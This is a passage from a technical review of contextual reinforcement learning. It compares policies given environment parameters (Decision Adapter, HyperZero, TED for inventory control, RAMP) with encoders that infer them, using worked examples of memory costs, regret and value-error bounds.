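Designers usually rescale c before using it as an input. If the training range maps to the interval from 0 to 1, a load of 0.7 kg becomes 0.545 and the 0.2 kg box becomes −0.59. The negative value shows before take-off that the 0.2 kg box lies outside the training range. PEARL's encoder doesn't provide this check, because its posterior narrows with every transition whether or not the task is familiar.

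Most work on contextual reinforcement learning concatenates c with the state, as in step 3. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp) calls this "no silver bullet", because it works better with some learning algorithms than others and adding c can change which training settings work. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) adds that concatenation ignores the fact that the state changes after every action, while a parameter such as floor friction stays the same for a long time.

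### The Decision Adapter

In the Decision Adapter, Beukman and colleagues give c to a hypernetwork instead of the main policy network. The hypernetwork generates the weights of a small adapter directly from c, and the policy adds the adapter's output to the features x that its earlier layers computed from the state. The later method of Benad and colleagues also uses a hypernetwork to generate adapter weights, but not directly from c, and trains it by predicting the dynamics. Beukman and colleagues train theirs on the usual actor and critic losses, so any standard algorithm can use the Decision Adapter without other changes.

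In the first experiment, the agent must keep a point on a line near zero. The point's velocity is c times the action, so a negative c reverses the effect of every action. Training used only four values of c (−5, −1, 1 and 5), and the tests covered 201 values from −10 to 10. All the policies were trained with soft actor-critic and had roughly the same number of learnable weights. The policy without c generalised badly, as expected when the right action changes sign. Concatenation did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best, including on values beyond ±5. In a second version, the velocity depended on two parameters, and the adapter again did best, followed by concatenation. Each result is an average over 16 training runs.

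On CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the advantage disappeared. Only the pole's length varied, and concatenation and the adapter both scored close to the maximum.

Beukman and colleagues then added inputs to c that had no effect on the physics and were always 1 in training and 0 in testing. Adding one did little harm, but the concatenating policy performed much worse with 20 than the adapter did with 100. The same pattern appeared with a four-legged robot trained at masses of 5, 35 and 75 and tested at masses from 0.5 to 100.

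Concatenation is probably so sensitive because an input that always equals 1 in training adds a constant offset to every unit in the first layer, and the rest of the network adjusts to that offset. When the input drops to 0, the offset vanishes, and with many such inputs the combined shift can be large. In contrast, the Decision Adapter computes the features x from the state alone. The test is artificial, since every irrelevant input changes at once, but a designer who is unsure which quantities matter may well include some that stay constant in training and change in deployment.

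### HyperZero

A hypernetwork can also generate the whole policy. In *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022) do this with HyperZero, a two-stage method that learns to imitate reinforcement learning.

In the first stage, a standard algorithm (TD3) trains a separate agent on each training task for 1 million steps. Each trained agent then runs for ten episodes to collect states $s$, the agent's actions $a^*$ and its value estimates $q^*$.

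In the second stage, a hypernetwork takes the task's reward and dynamics parameters and outputs every weight of a small policy $\hat\pi$ and a small value function $\hat Q$. It learns by minimising

$$\big(\hat Q(s,a^*) - q^*\big)^2 + \big(\hat\pi(s) - a^*\big)^2 + \big(r + \gamma \hat Q(s',\hat\pi(s')) - q^*\big)^2.$$

The first two terms train the generated networks to copy the trained agent. The third trains them to be consistent with each other under the recursion for Q. In a new task, the hypernetwork runs once, before the first step, and the small policy it produces then chooses every action.

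The HyperZero experiments simulated a cheetah, a walker and a finger that spins an object. The tasks differed in the desired speed, the size of a body part, or both. A random 85 per cent of the settings were used for training and the rest for testing. HyperZero earned higher returns than every baseline on all three robots, and its returns were often close to those of an agent trained on the test task itself.

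The most informative baseline was a policy with the task parameters concatenated to its input, trained on the same data with the same three-part loss. HyperZero outperformed it, which suggests that generating weights is better than adding inputs. But the two also differ in size. HyperZero's last layer learns 256 numbers for every weight it generates, whereas the baseline has only a single hidden layer of 256 units after the part the two methods share. Beukman and colleagues matched the number of weights, so their comparison is cleaner. They found a smaller and less consistent advantage for generating weights.

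Random splitting also makes the tests easy in one respect, because the cheetah's 40 target speeds were 0.5 apart and about 34 of them were in training, so a test speed almost always had a training speed next to it. PEARL was among the losing baselines, but this version learned to copy expert actions and adapted to each test task from near-optimal trajectories, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well PEARL does when it explores for itself.

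### Train, then estimate and decide

Inventory control suits a known-context policy well, because shops already keep the relevant numbers. In the problem studied by Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, a shop checks its stock every period and places an order, which arrives after a delay called the lead time. Customers who find the shelf empty leave, and the sale is lost. The cost of a period is

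$$C_t = h \cdot (\text{items left over}) + p \cdot (\text{sales lost}),$$

where h is the cost of holding an item and p the penalty for a lost sale. The state consists of the stock on hand, the orders on their way and the position in the demand cycle.

Their framework is called "Train, then Estimate and Decide" (TED). The table lists the environment parameters and the ranges used for training.

| Parameter | Training range |
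|---|---|
| Holding cost h | fixed at 1 |
| Penalty p | 2 to 100 |
| Length of the demand cycle | 1 to 7 periods |
| Mean demand, for each period of the cycle | 2 to 12 items |
| Standard deviation of demand, for each period | up to twice the mean |
| Probability of each lead time | 0 to 10 periods |
| Whether a later order can overtake an earlier one | yes or no |

During training, the simulator draws a set of parameters and generates 100 states with them before drawing the next set. In each state, it tries up to 16 promising order sizes, simulates 500 possible futures of 21 periods for each, and marks the cheapest. A neural network then learns to pick the marked order from the state and the parameters, which are concatenated as its input. The improved network guides the next round of simulation. Five rounds of 5 million states took about 16 hours on five large server processors.

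A real shop usually knows its costs and cycle length but not the distributions of demand and lead time. It can easily estimate the lead-time distribution by recording how long each order took and computing relative frequencies. Demand is harder to estimate because, on a day when the shelf empties, the shop records only what it sold. Average sales therefore underestimate demand, and a shop that relied on them would order too little, sell out again and keep its estimate too low.

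Temizöz and colleagues correct for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from the analysis of survival times. Suppose the shop sold 4, 6, 7 and 9 items on four days and ran out on the day it sold 6. Average sales are 6.5. The estimator treats demand on the day the shop ran out as unknown but above 6, and divides that day's weight of one quarter equally between the larger observed values, 7 and 9. This gives probabilities of 0.25 for 4 and 0.375 each for 7 and 9, with a mean of 7.0. TED computes the mean and standard deviation from this corrected distribution.

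The trained network takes the latest estimates and the current state and outputs an order. Its weights stay the same. Before the first sale, the method has no data for its estimates, so it assumes a constant demand of 12, the top of the training range, and the longest possible lead time.

### What an estimate costs

Even when no days sell out, a "known" mean is often a rough estimate. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, its variance is also 10, and the average of 25 days has a standard error of $\sqrt{10/25} = 0.63$.

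In a simple shop with instant delivery, a holding cost of 1 and a penalty of 9, the cheapest rule is to fill the shelf to 14 items every day. If the shop's estimate is one standard error too low, at 9.37, it fills the shelf to 13 and pays about 6 per cent more per day. If the estimate is one standard error too high, it fills the shelf to 15 and pays about 3 per cent more. The estimate is less accurate when demand is more erratic. Geometric demand with the same mean has a variance of 110, so 25 days of data give a standard error of 2.1, and it takes 275 days to reduce this to 0.63.

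TED's network receives an estimated mean but no measure of its reliability, whether the estimate comes after 25 days or 2,500. A VariBAD policy receives the variance of its belief, so it can be cautious while that variance is large. TED trains its network on the true parameters of each simulated shop, so the network has no chance to learn how to act on an uncertain estimate.

Temizöz and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the cost of estimation errors, in which early errors count for more than late ones. The proof changes the shop's costs and transitions but keeps the network's order the same, so it omits the main way a wrong estimate does damage, which is by leading the network to place a different order.

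### How TED scored

The baselines were two classical rules. A base-stock rule orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on order up to a fixed level, and a capped base-stock rule also limits the size of each order. Temizöz and colleagues tuned both by simulation for every test problem, using its true parameters. They are harder to beat than a fixed-parameter baseline because they too are adapted to each environment.

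The table shows how much the network saved compared with the two rules when it received the true parameters. The last two columns show how much less profit it made when it had to estimate the demand distribution than when it had the true parameters. In the bottom row, it also had to estimate the lead times.

| Test problems | Saving against base-stock | Saving against capped base-stock | Profit lost to estimation, 200 periods | Profit lost to estimation, 2,000 periods |
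|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand, fixed lead times (320) | 1.7–7.4% | 0.5–0.9% | 1.0–7.3% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Cyclic demand, fixed lead times (243) | 7.2–8.8% | 4.1–4.4% | 4.1–5.0% | 0.6–0.9% |
| Random lead times (240) | 1.5–2.6% | 1.3% | 2.0–3.0% | 0.3–0.6% |

The savings were largest for cyclical demand, which has no good classical rule. All three policies met nearly the same share of demand from stock, so the network's savings didn't come just from holding more stock.

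Estimation hurt performance at first. With steady demand and a penalty of 9, the network did 3.6 per cent worse after 200 periods than a base-stock rule that used the true distribution. After 2,000 periods it did 1.7 per cent better, although it still used estimates.

Temizöz and colleagues also trained a separate network for each of 35 test problems, and the single network's costs were on average only 0.2 per cent higher. Training the 35 networks took about 6 hours, or 10 minutes each. At that rate, the single network takes less time to train than separate networks once there are around 90 products, or fewer if the estimates change often, because each change would mean retraining a product's network.

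The remaining comparison was with six algorithms that learn an ordering rule while the shop operates. They start without pre-training, and several have guarantees about their worst-case losses. The tests covered every combination of two demand distributions with mean 10, two penalties, four lead times and four durations. The network earned more than the best of the six in 60 of the 64 cases, tied in one and earned less in three. Those four cases all had geometric demand, the shortest lead time and the higher penalty. The network's largest advantage was a profit per period of 39.9 against 36.7, after 200 periods with Poisson demand, a lead time of 7 and the lower penalty.

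Some of this advantage comes from prior knowledge. The network had trained on mean demands between 2 and 12, and its starting value of 12 happened to be close to the true mean of 10. For a shop with a mean of 3, it would order far too much at first.

### Fitted parameters as the task variable

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Using Model Parameters* (Hartmann and Azaria, 2022) proposes RAMP, which, unlike TED, does not require the designer to name the parameters it estimates. RAMP combines the two routes. It obtains z from context data, as an inferred-context policy does, but computes it by fitting a model instead of using an encoder.

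RAMP first trains a neural network to predict the next state in many environments. At the start, the environments share all 1,761 of its weights. RAMP then repeatedly finds the weight whose gradient differs most between environments and gives each environment its own copy, until each has its own copies of ten weights. These ten weights are the task variable. In a new environment, the agent gathers data for one episode, adjusts the ten weights to fit it, and passes them to the policy with the state.

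Several settings of the ten weights can describe the same environment equally well. Hartmann and Azaria therefore refit the weights at intervals while the policy trains, and give the policy a randomly chosen fit each time so that it doesn't rely on any single one.

In their test, a vehicle must cover 40 metres as fast as possible and cross a line at no more than 5 metres per second. All vehicles accelerate equally, but their brakes vary in strength by a factor of ten. Training used 22 vehicles. The two test vehicles had brake strengths of 0.175 and 0.925, both inside the training range of 0.1 to 1. The table gives averages over five training runs.

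| Agent | Average reward | Time with weak brakes | Time with strong brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the true brake strength as input | −0.1226 | 3.00 s | 1.98 s |
| RAMP | −0.1230 | 3.05 s | 2.04 s |
| MQL, a meta-learning method that reuses old data | −0.1510 | 3.18 s | 2.62 s |
| One policy with no information about the brakes | −0.1656 | 3.16 s | 3.38 s |

RAMP nearly matched the policy given the true value. The uninformed policy had to brake early enough for the weakest brakes, so it lost 1.4 seconds when the brakes were strong. RAMP needed a first episode to get its result, and in that episode the weak-braked vehicle crossed the line too fast. This is harmless in a simulator but could mean a crash on a road. The test is also very simple, since only one quantity varies and it shows up whenever the vehicle brakes.

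### A supplied label against an inferred one

Supervised learning allows a cleaner comparison of the two routes because it involves no exploration. In domain generalisation, a model trains on data from several environments and then makes predictions in a new one. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that diagnoses disease from scans made on different brands of machine. The model can receive the brand as a label E, or infer it from a set S of other scans from the same machine.

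Müller and colleagues prove that the set S can help only under two conditions. The environment must matter for the answer Y once the model has the input X, and the set must reveal something about the environment that X alone doesn't:

$$I(Y; E \mid X) > 0, \qquad I(E; S \mid X) > 0.$$

The first is related to Smirnov and colleagues' measure of how much a hidden parameter improves the prediction of the next state. If the edge of every scan reveals the brand, neither a label nor a set adds any information.

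Müller and colleagues' main test used artificial data from five environments. Within each environment the output rises with the input, but the pooled data slope downwards, so a model that ignores environments gets the direction wrong. Both the environment label and the summary inferred from the set greatly reduced the error. The label did slightly better, as they expected, since the set can't contain more information about the answer than the true label does. Neither the label nor the summary helped on two collections of photographs and drawings. A single picture was enough to identify its source in one collection, and even the true label didn't improve the predictions in the other.

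The small gap is consistent with a result in *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) about predictors that read earlier inputs from the same environment before answering. With no earlier inputs, the ideal predictor of this kind is identical to a model trained on the pooled data. As the number of inputs grows, its loss approaches that of a predictor given the environment label, provided the inputs eventually reveal everything relevant about the environment. The advantage of having the label therefore shrinks as data accumulate, much as TED's estimation losses shrink between 200 and 2,000 periods.

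The analogy with reinforcement learning is only partial. Müller and colleagues' sets consist of independent samples that take no effort to collect, whereas a drone has to fly to get its context data, and the data depend on how it flies. The head start therefore probably helps an agent more than it helps a classifier.

Unlike a label, a set of inputs can reveal that an environment is unfamiliar. Müller and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in every season except winter. Its error rose from 2.09 to 5.7 on winter data, and a model without the set did no better. But the distance from a set's summary to the training summaries perfectly distinguished winter from the other seasons, while the same test on single inputs was only slightly better than chance.

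### Where supplied parameters fail

TED assumes that the designer has named every parameter that affects the problem and that only the values are uncertain. Suppose two products have the same mean and standard deviation of demand, but one sells in bursts that last several days. TED's network receives the same inputs for both products, so it orders the same amounts, however much demand data is collected. RAMP or an encoder could in principle detect the difference if training included such bursts, because both use the transitions directly.

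Some relevant conditions are hard to express as numbers. Biedenkapp's examples include the traffic rules of a country a self-driving car has just entered and the role of a player in a team. Listing more parameters only partly helps, because concatenation works poorly with unnecessary parameters, as the CartPole experiment showed.

**Wrong values.** Beukman and colleagues gave their policies noisy parameters and found that performance fell as the noise increased. Under this noise, the Decision Adapter did only about as well as concatenation, despite its better architecture. Scale errors of a factor of 2 or 3 had little effect, but errors of several orders of magnitude reduced performance. A mistake in units can easily cause such an error. If the weighing scale reports 700 grams and the policy expects kilograms, the rescaled input is about 1,590 instead of 0.545.

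The network still beat the capped base-stock rule on average when mean demand was 13, just above TED's training limit of 12. The two were about equal at 15, and at 20 the network's costs were 6.9 per cent higher. The training limit for the penalty was 100, and the network still beat the rule at 125 but not at 150.

Wider training ranges help the network cover more problems, but they can lengthen training and make it slightly worse on some of them. Temizöz and colleagues trained one version only on penalties up to 50. It was marginally better than the standard network at a penalty of 39, but at 99 its costs were 2.9 per cent above the capped rule's, whereas the standard network's were 0.5 per cent below. Another version, with about twice the range for both quantities, took 24 hours to train instead of 16 and did slightly worse on most of the original problems.

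Quantities that determine the input size impose a harder limit on generalisation. The network has input slots for lead times of up to 10 periods, so it can't produce a valid order for a supplier with a lead time of 11.

If the parameter changes during an episode and a sensor reports it continuously, the policy can use the new value at the next step, which is quicker than waiting for an encoder to infer the change. A value estimated from past data can lag behind. For example, if mean demand is 10 for 200 days and then drops to 5, the average over the whole record is still 9 after another 50 days. Temizöz and colleagues suggest that drifting demand would need a different estimator, such as a time-series model, and leave this to future work. Their network handles regular changes, such as a weekly cycle, only because the cycle is one of its listed parameters.

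Even an up-to-date value doesn't let the policy anticipate the next change. TED optimises each order as if the present parameters will never change, because the designer has no model of how they might. Biedenkapp points out that the agent's own actions change some conditions. For example, a robot's battery drains faster when the robot moves faster. A policy trained with the charge held fixed during each episode could adjust to a low battery, but its training wouldn't reward saving power while the battery was still full.

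## What each route costs at inference: data, memory and error

At deployment, a known-context policy stores a few numbers, such as the weight of a box. An inferred-context policy needs transitions from its current environment. Storing them would take little memory on most robots, and an encoder like PEARL's doesn't need to keep them at all. Collecting them is a bigger problem than storing them, because the agent has to act before it knows which environment it is in.

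### The size of the context data

Take a simulated robot with 20 state readings and 6 action values. One transition holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state, which makes 20 + 6 + 1 + 20 = 47 numbers. The two practice episodes that Rakelly and colleagues gave PEARL supply 400 transitions. At 4 bytes per number, they take

$$400 \times 47 \times 4 = 75{,}200 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 75 KB. The network that reads them is bigger. The encoder for a simulated cheetah in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* has about 145,000 weights, which take 580 KB.

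Stored transitions take much more memory when the observations are images. An 84 by 84 colour image takes 21 KB at one byte per colour value, and each transition needs one image from before the action and one from after it. Four hundred transitions therefore take about 17 MB, or half that if the agent stores each image only once. That is negligible on a workstation, but a server running a thousand agents at 17 MB each would need 17 GB.

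### Running totals instead of data

PEARL's published test procedure encodes the whole growing set of transitions again after each episode. Once training has ended, this is unnecessary, because the belief needs only the two running totals per component mentioned earlier, the total precision $\Lambda$ and the precision-weighted total of the means $\eta$. When transition n arrives, the encoder computes its factor and the agent updates

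$$\Lambda_n = \Lambda_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \eta_n = \eta_{n-1} + \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\eta_n}{\Lambda_n}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda_n}.$$

The two transitions in the worked example give $\Lambda = 6$ and $\eta = 4.4$. If a third transition has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, its precision is 5, so the totals become 11 and 8.4 and the new mean is 0.764. The agent can then delete the transition. With five components, it stores everything it has learned about the environment in ten numbers, or 40 bytes, whether it has seen 400 transitions or 4 million.

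Multiplying both totals by 100/400 also corrects for the mismatch between the 400 test transitions and the 100 used in training, because it leaves the mean unchanged and restores the width the policy trained on.

Encoders that average their outputs need even less memory. The cheetah encoder above outputs ten numbers per transition and averages them over transitions to get z, so it only needs to store a running mean and a counter. Processing each new transition takes about 144,000 multiplications, fewer than the 202,000 the policy network uses to choose an action.

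### When the totals are not enough

An encoder that is still learning needs the original transitions, because each weight update changes the factors it would assign to them, and a total built from outdated factors can't be corrected. PEARL therefore keeps its replay buffers throughout training and draws fresh context sets from them. Shokry and colleagues' peg-in-hole robot, which adjusts its encoder by gradient descent at deployment, must also keep its recent transitions.

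Training needs far more storage than deployment, but most of it isn't needed to infer the context. The cheetah experiments used 20 training tasks, each with a buffer of 200,000 transitions. At 41 numbers per transition (this cheetah has 17 state readings), the buffers take about 656 MB. A known-context policy trained off-policy would need a similar buffer for its critic.

The totals also fail when the environment changes, because they weight old transitions as heavily as new ones. Suppose a drone has gathered 400 equally informative transitions with a light box, and someone swaps in a heavy one. After 100 more transitions, the light box still accounts for 80 per cent of the evidence. The usual remedy is to multiply both totals by a number such as 0.99 before each update, which would reduce the light box's share to 36 per cent after the same 100 transitions. But the belief can then never become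 more precise than about 100 transitions would make it, even if the load stays the same. A designer who wants a sharp cut-off can instead store the last few hundred factors and subtract each one as it expires. At 40 bytes per factor, 400 factors take 16 KB.

An attention encoder reweights the stored records at each decision, so a running total cannot replace them. The agent can still discard the raw data and keep one encoded vector, a token, per transition. For 64 by 64 colour images, a token of 128 numbers takes 48 times less memory than the pair of images it encodes.

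### Recurrent, sliding-window and attention encoders

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares the main kinds of memory using the same learning algorithm and inputs. Its full-history transformer caches an internal representation of every past step. The cache grows by 6 KB per step, about 33 times the size of the raw 47-number transition, and reaches about 5 GB after a day at ten decisions per second.

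An agent can also store only its encoded history and reprocess all of it at every step, which saves memory but takes more time. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), a small transformer that did this stored 8.2 KB after 33 steps and 262 KB after 1,024, and each step took longer than the last. A recurrent network (a GRU) in the same experiments stored 128 bytes and took a constant 0.55 milliseconds per step on a processor.

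The table shows the memory one agent needs at deployment. The networks differ in width, so only the growth in memory from one column to the next can be compared fairly.

| Encoder | After 400 steps | After a day at ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL's running totals, five components | 40 bytes | 40 bytes |
| GRU with 32 units | 128 bytes | 128 bytes |
| Sliding window of 40 steps | 246 KB | 246 KB |
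| Short buffer plus rewritten summary | 250 KB | 250 KB |
| Full-history transformer | 2.5 MB | 5.3 GB |

Computation can grow faster than storage. A transformer that reads E episodes of T transitions as one sequence compares every transition with every other, which takes about $E^2T^2$ comparisons. *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to $E^2 + T^2$ by encoding each episode separately and then comparing only the episode summaries. For ten episodes of 200 transitions, that means about 40,000 comparisons instead of 4 million, provided the agent has saved the summaries of the other nine episodes and encodes only the current one. Encoding all ten again would take about 400,000.

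A sliding window uses a fixed amount of memory because it drops everything older than its length. This does no harm when the evidence recurs, as it does for a drone whose load affects every movement, but the agent can fail when the evidence appears only once. In one test by Wang, Xue and colleagues, the agent sees a cue at the entrance of a 128-cell corridor and needs it at the far end, long after a 40-step window has dropped it. A recurrent network could keep the cue, but it has to store the most recent steps in the same small state, and Shala and colleagues add that recurrent encoders tend to favour recent transitions.

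The fourth row of the table is Wang, Xue and colleagues' own design, which attends to a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and carries a summary of four vectors. When the buffer fills, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then empties the buffer. In two of their four test environments, the agents ran for 4,000 steps, eight times the length of a training task. The summary agent maintained its performance with about 1 per cent of the full-history transformer's memory and finished ahead of every other design, while the agents with growing memories got worse. It also recovered better than the growing and recurrent memories when the hidden layout changed mid-run. These results come from three training runs per method on small games, so it is unclear how well they carry over to robots.

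On the usual robot benchmarks, order and attention make little difference. The next table shows zero-shot scores from *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* for four encoders inside the same method, tested on in-distribution tasks. The first three rows are returns and the last is a success rate.

| Task family | Plain average | Attention, no order | GRU | Transformer |
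|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running direction | 650 | 454 | 231 | 593 |
| Cheetah, target speed | 664 | 670 | 428 | 678 |
| Finger, spinning speed | 947 | 694 | 568 | 971 |
| Robot arm, pressing a button | 100% | 97% | 35% | 100% |

The plain average does well because a single transition is usually enough to identify the task in these simulators. The finger is an exception because its actions don't affect the reward until it touches the object it has to spin. Many of its transitions therefore carry no information, and the transformer can learn to ignore them.

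Order can still be useful. In *SplAgger*, Beck and Vuorio (2024) confirmed that order-free encoders help even when the agent trains only to maximise return, but they also found several conditions in which order-sensitive parts did better. Their encoder combines both and beat all their baselines on control and memory tasks. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier proofs showed the full history is sufficient for learning values in context, but not that it is necessary. The paper then builds a network that compresses the history while reading it.

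### Acting before the evidence is in

The reward an agent loses while it infers the context usually matters more than the memory it uses. Suppose a policy that knows the load earns 1 per step, and a policy still inferring it earns 0.4 per step for its first 400 steps, a loss of 240. That is 24 per cent of the possible reward if the job lasts 1,000 steps, and 0.24 per cent if it lasts 100,000.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on regret, the reward lost compared with an agent that knows the task from the start. The proof uses a family of simple choice problems with two sets of actions. The first set contains the best action for each task, and the second contains actions that are never best but whose outcomes reveal the task. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tasks, and in each one the best action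 gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. Trying the first set one by one gives an average regret of 49.5. If each action in the second set answers one yes-or-no question, seven of them identify the task, for a regret of 7, while a known-context policy avoids both losses.

The cheetah paper reports scores for the same agents from their first step and after a few practice episodes, which suggests how large the loss is on standard robot tasks. For the ant with an unknown running direction, the paper's own method scored 756 without practice and 863 with it, a loss of 12 per cent. The loss was 8 per cent for the cheetah with an unknown target speed, 4 per cent for the hopper with an unknown mass, and zero in three of the nine task families. An agent can identify these tasks quickly, so the results probably understate the loss for an agent that has to search.

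Practice can also lower returns. On the finger task, FOCAL averaged 747 without practice and 610 after it, possibly because the data an agent collects for itself differs from the training data, as described earlier.

### How accuracy grows with context

In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a frozen network gains from more context. They trained a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action, on a grid where hidden rules change how commands move the agent. For example, one rule rotates every command by 90 degrees, and another adds a wind that blows south. They trained the model on nine rules one at a time, then tested it on ten pairs of rules that had never appeared together in training. The model's accuracy at predicting the agent's next position rose from 31.6 per cent with no context to 69.3 per cent with 256 transitions.

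This result is about prediction. To test control, they used models from a separate set of training runs to plan routes to a goal within 28 moves.

| Context given to the model | Prediction accuracy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| 256 transitions, same rules | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| 256 transitions, same rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| One transition, repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |
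| 256 transitions from the wrong rules | 22.0% | 2.4% |

Data from another map worked almost as well, so the context helped by showing what actions do under the current rules. Data from the wrong rules was worse than no data, so keeping old data after the environment changes can hurt an agent. The model also gained little from repeated copies of one transition, so the number of stored transitions is a poor measure of how much information an agent has.

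These scores don't count the moves needed to collect the context. A random walker collected the 256 transitions before the test began, using about nine times as many moves as the planner was allowed for the task. An agent that had to make those moves during the task would make up for them only if the task were long.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better control either. As Yan and colleagues increased the training compute, the gain in prediction accuracy from 256 transitions of context stayed near its peak, at about 34.5 percentage points, while the gain in goals reached fell from 45.9 points to 26.6. Under a rule that blocks sideways movement in some rows, extra context raised overall accuracy from 66.8 to 87.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on the blocked moves, the ones that matter to a robot near a wall, from 52.6 to 0.4 per cent.

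### How much a wrong z can cost

The bound on value error given earlier, from *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, depends heavily on the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. With a transition error of 0.01, the bound is almost uninformative at a discount of 0.99, but at a discount of 0.9 it limits the value error to 0.9 out of a possible 10.

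The reward error and the transition error in the bound are each a sum of three errors: the information the model loses when it compresses states into features, the error it makes even when it knows the task, and the further error from using z in place of the true task. An exact known statistic would remove only the third error, and an inaccurate one would bring it back.

Part of the problem is the formula. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard argument lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track instead how much the true and the predicted futures still overlap. Let $\epsilon^R$ be the largest error in predicting a reward, and $\epsilon^P$ the largest error in predicting the next state, measured by adding up the differences in probability over all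 possible next states. This sum is twice the total variation used in the earlier bound. For $\epsilon^P = 0.01$, at least 37 per cent of the probability still overlaps after 200 steps, where the standard argument allows for none. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma\left(1-\epsilon^P/2\right)},$$

and they prove that no smaller bound holds in general. With no reward error and $\epsilon^P = 0.01$, it gives 33 out of 100 at a discount of 0.99, where the standard formula for such rewards gives 49.5. At 0.9, the two give 0.43 and 0.45.

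A third of the possible return is still a large error, because the bound covers the worst case. Lobel and Parr reach that case with an agent that, in one of two versions of the world, has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. A drone that might crash is in a similar position, but the bound is far too pessimistic for one that drifts slightly and corrects itself. The bound compares the return of one policy in two worlds. A policy optimised in the wrong world can fall short of the best policy for the right world by up to twice the bound.

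Neither formula includes the number of transitions, so a designer can't use them to decide how long an agent should practise. The cheetah paper estimated the three errors separately, using extra networks that were given the true task. The error from using z was generally the largest, which suggests where to look for improvement. The paper measured distances between predicted features rather than between probabilities, so these estimates can't be substituted into the bound.

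### When each route is cheaper

| Situation | Cheaper route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scale, a label or a database supplies the quantity before the start | Known-context | The agent needs no practice steps |
| The job lasts a few hundred steps, or early mistakes cause damage | Known-context | There is no time to earn back a clumsy start |
| The job lasts many thousands of steps and early mistakes are harmless | Inferred-context, if measuring costs more than the practice | The loss at the start becomes a tiny share of the total |
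| Nobody can name or measure what differs between environments | Inferred-context | Transitions can reveal differences that no one listed |
| A frozen encoder keeps running totals | No real difference in memory | Inference needs about 40 bytes |
| The encoder attends to a long history, or keeps learning from images | Known-context | Inference needs megabytes or gigabytes |
| The environment changes and a sensor reports the change | Known-context | The policy can respond at the next step |
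| The environment changes and no sensor reports it | Inferred-context, with a memory that forgets | A stored value would stay wrong |

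## Results against policies that treat every environment alike

Inferring a task variable takes practice steps, and supplying one takes a measurement. Either is worthwhile only if the policy then achieves a higher return than a fixed-parameter baseline, so the benefit depends on how good that baseline is.

A fair baseline trains on the same range of environments as the methods it is compared with, for the same number of steps, with the same learning algorithm and a network of similar size. If a drone's baseline were trained only with a 0.7 kg box, a comparison over loads from 0.46 to 0.90 kg would mostly measure the benefit of varied training, which domain randomisation provides without a context variable z. The baseline should also have no memory, since a recurrent policy can infer its environment from recent observations. Interpolation and extrapolation need separate scores, because a policy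 can do very well between its training loads and badly beyond them.

### Early results with CARL

Benjamins and colleagues made an early comparison using CARL, a benchmark library that makes quantities such as gravity, mass and friction adjustable in standard control problems. They trained agents across a range of these values, with or without the values appended to the state. According to *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024), knowing the values did not always help, and the comparison included no agents that inferred them.

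The kind of variation in CARL may explain part of this. Benad and colleagues point out that CARL mostly shifts continuous quantities without changing what each action means, which usually leaves the environments overlapping. Their Actuator Inversion Benchmark (AIB) mixes overlapping and non-overlapping environments.

### When no single policy can work

The distinction between overlapping and non-overlapping environments has a formal version. Rescale the return in each environment to a common range and write it as $\bar J_c(\pi)$, with $\pi_c^*$ the best policy for environment parameters c. A set of environments is non-overlapping if there is some $\epsilon > 0$ such that every policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ satisfies

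$$\max_c \big[\bar J_c(\pi_c^*) - \bar J_c(\pi)\big] \ge \epsilon.$$

In a non-overlapping set of environments, a policy that treats every environment alike loses at least $\epsilon$ in at least one of them, however it is trained. In an overlapping set, such a policy can have an arbitrarily small worst-case loss.

Actuator inversion, in which the environment responds to action a as if it were $c\,a$ with c equal to 1 or −1, shows where the loss comes from. Let $-\pi$ be the policy that always does the opposite of $\pi$. Running $\pi$ with reversed wiring has the same effect as running $-\pi$ with normal wiring, provided the task itself is symmetric, so the average return over the two wirings is

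$$\tfrac12\big[J_{+1}(\pi) + J_{-1}(\pi)\big] = \tfrac12\big[J_{+1}(\pi) + J_{+1}(-\pi)\big].$$

If a policy and its opposite can't both reach the goal, at least one term on the right is close to zero, so the average can't be much above half of the best possible return, no matter how the policy is trained.

AIB has milder cases too. In its permutation environments, the simulator swaps two control channels, so a push of $(a_x, a_y)$ acts as $(a_y, a_x)$. A push along the diagonal has the same effect under both wirings, which leaves a fixed policy something to work with. In another environment the agent must hold a number x near zero while x changes at the rate

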